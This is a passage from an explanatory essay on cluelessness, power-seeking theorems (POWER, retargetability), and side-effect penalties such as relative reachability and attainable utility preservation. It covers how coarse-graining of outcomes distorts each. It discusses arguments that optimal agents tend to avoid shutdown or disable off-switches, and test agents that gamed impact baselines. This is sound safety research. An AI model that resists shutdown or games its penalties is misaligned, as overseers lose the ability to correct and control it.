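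Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), looks for guidance in statistics. Even if we can't trace the results of one act, we may know that acts of its type tend to turn out well. This is persuasive for results people have observed many times, but nobody has records of what a type of act does over a thousand years.

Others question how Lenman set up the problem. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that comparing an act's results with those of an alternative presupposes a fact about what would have happened. We made the same assumption whenever we held all the noise fixed and compared two histories. If the noise is real chance, there may be no such fact, but the two probability distributions still exist. Joe Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, suggests that consequentialists could accept their ignorance of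 most moral facts. They could also test their theory on "closed scenarios", which rule out distant effects by stipulation. The two-bit world is a closed scenario if nothing exists outside it.

The debate is still active. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that people are unaware of so many possible consequences that they can't justify preferring any act to another based on its total effects. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for an essay competition on this argument, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry.

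The proposal closest to defining goals over predictable consequences is in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025). They suggest setting aside the people for whom we have no idea which act would be better and deciding based on everyone else. The donor would then ignore K and give because of the 5 units. Kollin and colleagues think this favours helping people in the near future over trying to shape the distant one. The main objection is that their rule can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They reply that a natural way of extending the rule to sequences of choices prevents anyone from exploiting the circle.

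## Measuring power and side effects with coarse variables

We often call someone powerful without knowing what they want. A person with money, good health and free time is well placed to pursue almost any goal. Researchers have measured this kind of power by averaging over goals, and the result depends heavily on what they count as a separate outcome. The same difficulty arises when we want a machine to do its job without disturbing everything else.

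### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's POWER in a Markov decision process. They draw a reward function R at random, which gives every state a reward, and find the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most from the present state s. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If V*(s) is the total that the best policy earns, then

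POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front rescales the total so that an agent earning 1 at every later step scores exactly 1.

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A machine that is switched off for good stays in one state, so its POWER is 0.5. If an agent can move to either of two states and stay there, it gets the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With n such states, the average is n/(n+1). An agent that can stay in its present state but can visit a second one for only one step at a time has a POWER below 2/3, about 0.58 if it is very patient, because it can collect the second reward at most every other step.

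The theorems don't require uniform rewards. Suppose we can relabel some states so that everything an agent could do from state s′ becomes something it could do from state s. If a reward function favours s′, swapping the rewards of the relabelled states gives one that favours s. So among all the ways of rearranging the same rewards, at least as many favour s as favour s′. Turner and colleagues mean this when they say that states with more options have more POWER for "most" reward functions.

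Similar theorems apply to behaviour. Under certain conditions, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future tend to end up where the most lasting possibilities are, so they tend to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost stays in a single "game over" state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

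Seeking POWER isn't always the best plan, however. In one of their examples, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This can happen when the first action leads to a choice of three end states and the second reaches two of them sooner. A patient agent takes the longer route only if the third end state is the best.

POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so it would wrongly count anyone who can buy a lottery ticket as having the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, based on the best policy the agent knows of. In their example, the agent can reach two of five end states only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5, one that can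 find the three easy end states scores 0.75, and one that can find all five scores 0.83. The second version is closer to the idea of a predictable consequence, because it excludes results that the agent couldn't knowingly bring about.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to agents that don't optimise anything. The extended result requires only that changing a setting can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. For example, a program might read a number from 1 to 6 and choose option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise. If B stands for a larger set of outcomes than A, five of the six settings lead to the larger set. The result doesn't apply to a program that chooses A whatever the setting.

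### What the theorems leave open

The claim about "most" rearrangements of the rewards counts each one equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the problem is serious. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime. The existence of these rearrangements doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. He argues the same of an artificial agent that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

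This seems right, though limited. The theorems describe which behaviour a set of reward functions would favour, but we need to know about the training process to say which reward functions are likely. Thorstad also objects that an agent with a lot of POWER is simply well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. More argument is needed to show that it would disempower people.

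In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks whether any measure of power could rank every position an agent might be in. He represents a position by the lotteries it makes available, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

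Tarsney's proof uses two positions that are easy to describe with three outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 60 percent and leave the others at 20 percent each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 0.8 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 0.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the first position has the higher average, 0.625 to 0.6, but other distributions would favour the second. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents will choose unless we know something about their goals.

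He thinks the theory predicts more about agents that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because nearly every agent would want such power. He adds that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. For instance, nobody can choose the microstate of a gas. How finely we distinguish outcomes also has a large effect on POWER.

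### A speck of dust

If every end state has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, someone who faces a lottery over 1,000 outcomes and can't influence it has an expected reward of 0.5. The expected reward is 0.75 for someone who can choose freely among three careers, and 0.999 for someone who can choose freely among 1,000 positions for a speck of dust. Averaging over rewards therefore already discounts noise, but it counts trivial control as power, and in this case as more power than choosing a career.

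The distortion is worse when an end state includes both a career and a position for the speck, which gives 3,000 end states. In the table, whatever the person doesn't control is random.

| What the person controls | Value if each of the 3,000 states has its own reward | Value if only the career affects the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Career | 0.508 | 0.75 |
| Speck | 0.946 | 0.5 |
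| Both | 0.9997 | 0.75 |

Choosing a career is worth almost nothing in the first column because each career comes with 1,000 possible positions of the speck, each with its own reward. The person is choosing among three averages, each taken over 1,000 random numbers and so very close to 0.5. The fine description therefore exaggerates control over the speck and hides control over the career.

Now suppose that the outcome matters a year from now, and that draughts scatter the dust within an hour. The speck's position is then a dissipated consequence. If we keep only the variables that carry the person's influence for a year, we drop the speck and get the figures in the last column. If we kept the speck, placing it would no longer earn any credit, but the choice of career would still be valued at only 0.508.

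If the person instead sets the speck in a block of clear resin, its position may outlast the career. A rule that keeps every lasting variable would then keep the speck's position, and the figures in the first column wouldn't change. We could still exclude its position by deciding that it doesn't matter, but that means judging which goals are worth counting, and averaging over goals was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

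We can do the same calculation for the two-bit world, giving each of the four combinations of K and N its own reward at a chosen step. Suppose an agent sets one bit and leaves the other to a fair coin toss. Setting K gets it 0.617, whichever step is rewarded. Setting N gets it 0.593 if the reward comes at step one, but only 0.513 at step ten. If the rewards depend only on K, setting K is worth 0.667 and setting N is worth 0.5. POWER is therefore higher for K than for N even without coarse variables, and the gap grows at later steps, but counting N as part of the outcome slightly understates the value of setting K.

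Thorstad uses a similar example against the argument that agents will avoid being switched off. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the agent could otherwise end up in any of three states, a single "off" state would be the best of the four for a quarter of reward functions. If Dreamland replaces it with 97 states, the best state is in Dreamland for 97 percent of reward functions.

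One response is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second response, but points out that it gives up the method of counting states that the original argument depended on. The second response amounts to choosing a coarse-graining, and persistence can't be the basis for that choice, because an agent in Dreamland could count the same sheep forever.

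The problem also affects proposals to give AI systems the goal of increasing human power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design such an objective. It covers a wide range of possible human goals, allows for people's limited rationality and gives less credit for power that is unequally shared. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes its measures of individual power as essentially functions of the effective number of goals a person can attain. If each position of the speck counted as a separate goal, a system could score well by giving people tweezers to move it, even if they gained no control over anything they cared about.

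### Penalising change

A robot that takes the shortest route across a room may break a vase because nobody told it not to. Designers can't list every accident in advance, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on side effects. Penalizing every change would not work, since even a clap alters the path of nearly every molecule in a hall.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, call this the fundamental challenge. They give an AI the utility function

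U = u − μR

where u is its task, R is a penalty for its impact, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To measure impact, they compare the world if the AI is turned on (X) with the world if a faulty signal leaves it off (¬X). Their example of an excusable effect is an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. They count this as low impact because the AI could not have predicted it. In the terms used here, they want to penalise predictable consequences but not dissipated ones.

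Their first proposal is to choose millions or billions of variables as different from one another as possible, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables divide possible worlds into cells, and R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any cell. They expect that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these variables.

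As written, though, the formula becomes weaker as the number of variables grows. Suppose there are 100 variables, each like a fair coin toss, and the AI makes the first always come up heads. Each cell had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so no cell's probability changes by more than that, and R is less than 10⁻³⁰. We could instead use the largest change in the probability of any set of cells, which is 0.5 here. But this can be too strict. If an AI raises the chance of heads from 50 to 51 percent for each of 10,000 variables, the probability of some set of cells changes by about 0.68, even though the change in each variable is too small for anyone to notice.

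Another proposal uses utility functions in place of variables. It takes a large set of them, meant to include everything people might care about, and checks that turning on the AI makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. A third proposal requires choosing neither variables nor utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace almost certainly had very little impact. For an AI, they would ask how much of all the data about the world 50 years later an ideal observer would need, on average, to reach ten-to-one odds on whether the AI had been turned on, with a larger share indicating a lower impact.

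This last proposal uses dissipation directly, so it would leave out any pain the Londoner felt or caused, just as a goal limited to lasting variables would leave out the dental patient's pain.

A strict penalty can also make an AI useless. Even news of its actions could affect politics or later research, so Armstrong and Levinstein propose ways to allow particular effects. In one example, two AIs help aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate and is designed to consider only worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. In fact both AIs are on and both give correct coordinates, so the laser hits the asteroid.

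### Counting the states that remain in reach

Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, introduced, penalises an agent for putting states out of reach. Let s be the state after the agent acts and s′ the state if it had done nothing. The penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(ρ(s′, y) − ρ(s, y), 0)

where the sum is over all n states y of the world. Here ρ(s, y) is 1 if the agent can be sure of getting from s to y eventually and 0 if it can't get there at all. (Another version also counts the time it takes.)

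In their example the agent can break one or both of two vases, so there are four states, all reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4. Earlier methods penalised the agent only for losing the ability to restore the original state, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was no larger than for breaking one.

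The baseline used for a side-effect penalty matters too. In a simulated sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for differences from the starting state, and it took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. In another test, the penalty compared the present with a world where the agent had never acted. The agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back so that it broke. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and following the consequences forward, prevented both behaviours. This baseline can still fail. If an agent is driving a car, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

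These experiments used small grids, where a state records only the positions of a few objects. In a full description of a room, every action leaves its own permanent pattern in the motion of the molecules. After any action, the agent could no longer reach any of the exact states that would have followed from doing nothing. Moving a finger would therefore get the same penalty as breaking a vase, although relative reachability was meant to penalize larger effects more.

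Noise can have the opposite effect. Suppose that a speck of dust jumps to a random position at every step and that its position counts as part of the state. To reach a particular state, the agent has to wait for the speck to land in a particular position. If each step of delay reduces ρ by 1 percent, 1,000 possible positions cut the penalty for breaking a vase to about a tenth of its usual size, and a million cut it to about a ten-thousandth.

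For larger worlds, Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states, or learning from people which states deserve more weight. They also suggest defining a distance between states, and counting a state as partly reachable if the agent can get to a similar one. Each of these would solve the dust problem if someone chose the sample, weights or distance so that dust made no difference.

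### Random goals as a safeguard

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the ability to achieve other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most it could earn under Rᵢ after taking action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

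R(s, a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Increases count as well as decreases because an agent that disables its off-switch improves its prospects under nearly every goal. Relative reachability is a special case, in which each auxiliary reward function rewards reaching one particular state.

Surprisingly, agents with randomly generated auxiliary rewards avoided side effects in five small grid worlds. They did not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on its belt or block a pallet that a person was waiting for. In one test, five random reward functions were enough. Turner and colleagues explain that an agent able to achieve one goal can usually achieve others, so protecting arbitrary goals also tends to protect goals the designers forgot to mention.

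The random rewards still depended on a choice of variables, because they applied to the states of the grid, even though nobody had to specify what a side effect was. Suppose the agent can keep a vase or break it, and each outcome has a random reward. Breaking the vase removes the option of keeping it, which lowers the reward the agent can earn by 0.167 on average. Now suppose a speck of dust can be in any of 1,000 positions that the agent can't control, and each combination of vase and dust position has its own random reward. Breaking the vase then lowers the reward the agent can earn by only 0.005 on average. If the agent could instead place the speck anywhere, sealing it in one position would lower that reward by almost 0.5.

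Larger environments force designers to make this choice explicitly. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game based on the Game of Life, in which small disturbances can spread chaotically, and reported that methods like these needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to this game. Because learning to optimise random rewards over complete observations would have taken far too much data, the researchers trained a network to compress each observation into one number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

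That number is a learned coarse variable, but the network that produces it was trained to reconstruct the screen. A network trained this way doesn't necessarily pick out the variables that matter far away, as Koch-Janusz and Ringel's experiments with spins showed, even if it works well in one game.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to allow any scoring function in place of Qᵢ. It also adjusts λ while the agent is running, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. To use this guarantee, someone must first define an undesirable outcome, which again involves choosing variables.

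### Resources as summaries

Wentworth has suggested a way to recognise some of these variables from the structure of the world. He starts from coherence theorems, which show that an agent that never wastes resources must act as if it were maximising expected utility. To find agents in a physical system using these theorems, we would first have to know what the resources are, and defining a resource as something agents want would be circular. Wentworth calls this the "measuring stick of utility" problem.

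Wentworth's example in *Distributed Decisions* is a company that makes its goods in Shenzhen and sells them in upstate New York. A cashier in New York doesn't need to know how station 13 on the assembly line works. But if the station spends an extra 10 cents on each item, the cashier has to charge about 10 cents more, and if the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's cashiers together have to sell 10,000 fewer. Nearly all the information relevant to each decision is local. Distant decisions affect one another only through a few totals, such as dollars and items, and he proposes that these totals are the resources.

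Wentworth also reaches this idea by considering optimisation at a distance, where only a small summary of an agent's actions affects the target. The coherence theorems apply only if more of a resource is always better and amounts add up across decisions. His generalised statistical theorem gives some support for the second condition, because its summaries are sums of local contributions.

This proposal handles the speck in resin better than persistence alone does. The speck's position lasts, but no decision elsewhere depends on it, while decisions throughout the company depend on how much money is left. The proposal also explains why choosing a career matters more, since a salary affects thousands of later decisions.

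Lasting totals are not always resources, however. Electric charge is conserved and adds up exactly across all of a company's buildings, but nobody wants as much of it as possible. The requirement that more is always better excludes charge only by referring to what agents want, which brings back part of the circularity. Wentworth also excludes summaries that nobody's actions control, such as facts about concrete that someone could learn from a shop's walls and that would also be true of the factory's walls.

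Another difficulty, which Lang raised in a comment, is that people use up resources, whereas the summaries in the Telephone Theorem are conserved. A house will also eventually collapse and leave no trace, even though it seems to be a lasting result of the builders' actions. As a partial answer, Lang suggested that money someone spends is not destroyed, because the seller now has it. He also wondered whether information is the more basic resource, since a person who needs money for a house first needs to know how to earn it.

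Fuel shows why the partial answer isn't enough. When an engine burns a litre of petrol, all of the energy still exists, mostly as slightly warmer air, but the driver can no longer direct it towards moving the car. Likewise, the money that matters to a buyer is the part of the total they can still choose how to spend.

Wentworth replied that he shared most of Lang's confusions. He agreed that a resource has to be more than a well-conserved summary, and thought the missing conditions concerned additivity and controllability, or "ownership". He had not yet worked out what distinguishes an action from an observation when the agent and its surroundings jointly determine a summary, or exactly over what distance or length of time a summary has to be conserved. For example, a shop's cash may need to last only until the next delivery, but its reputation for decades.
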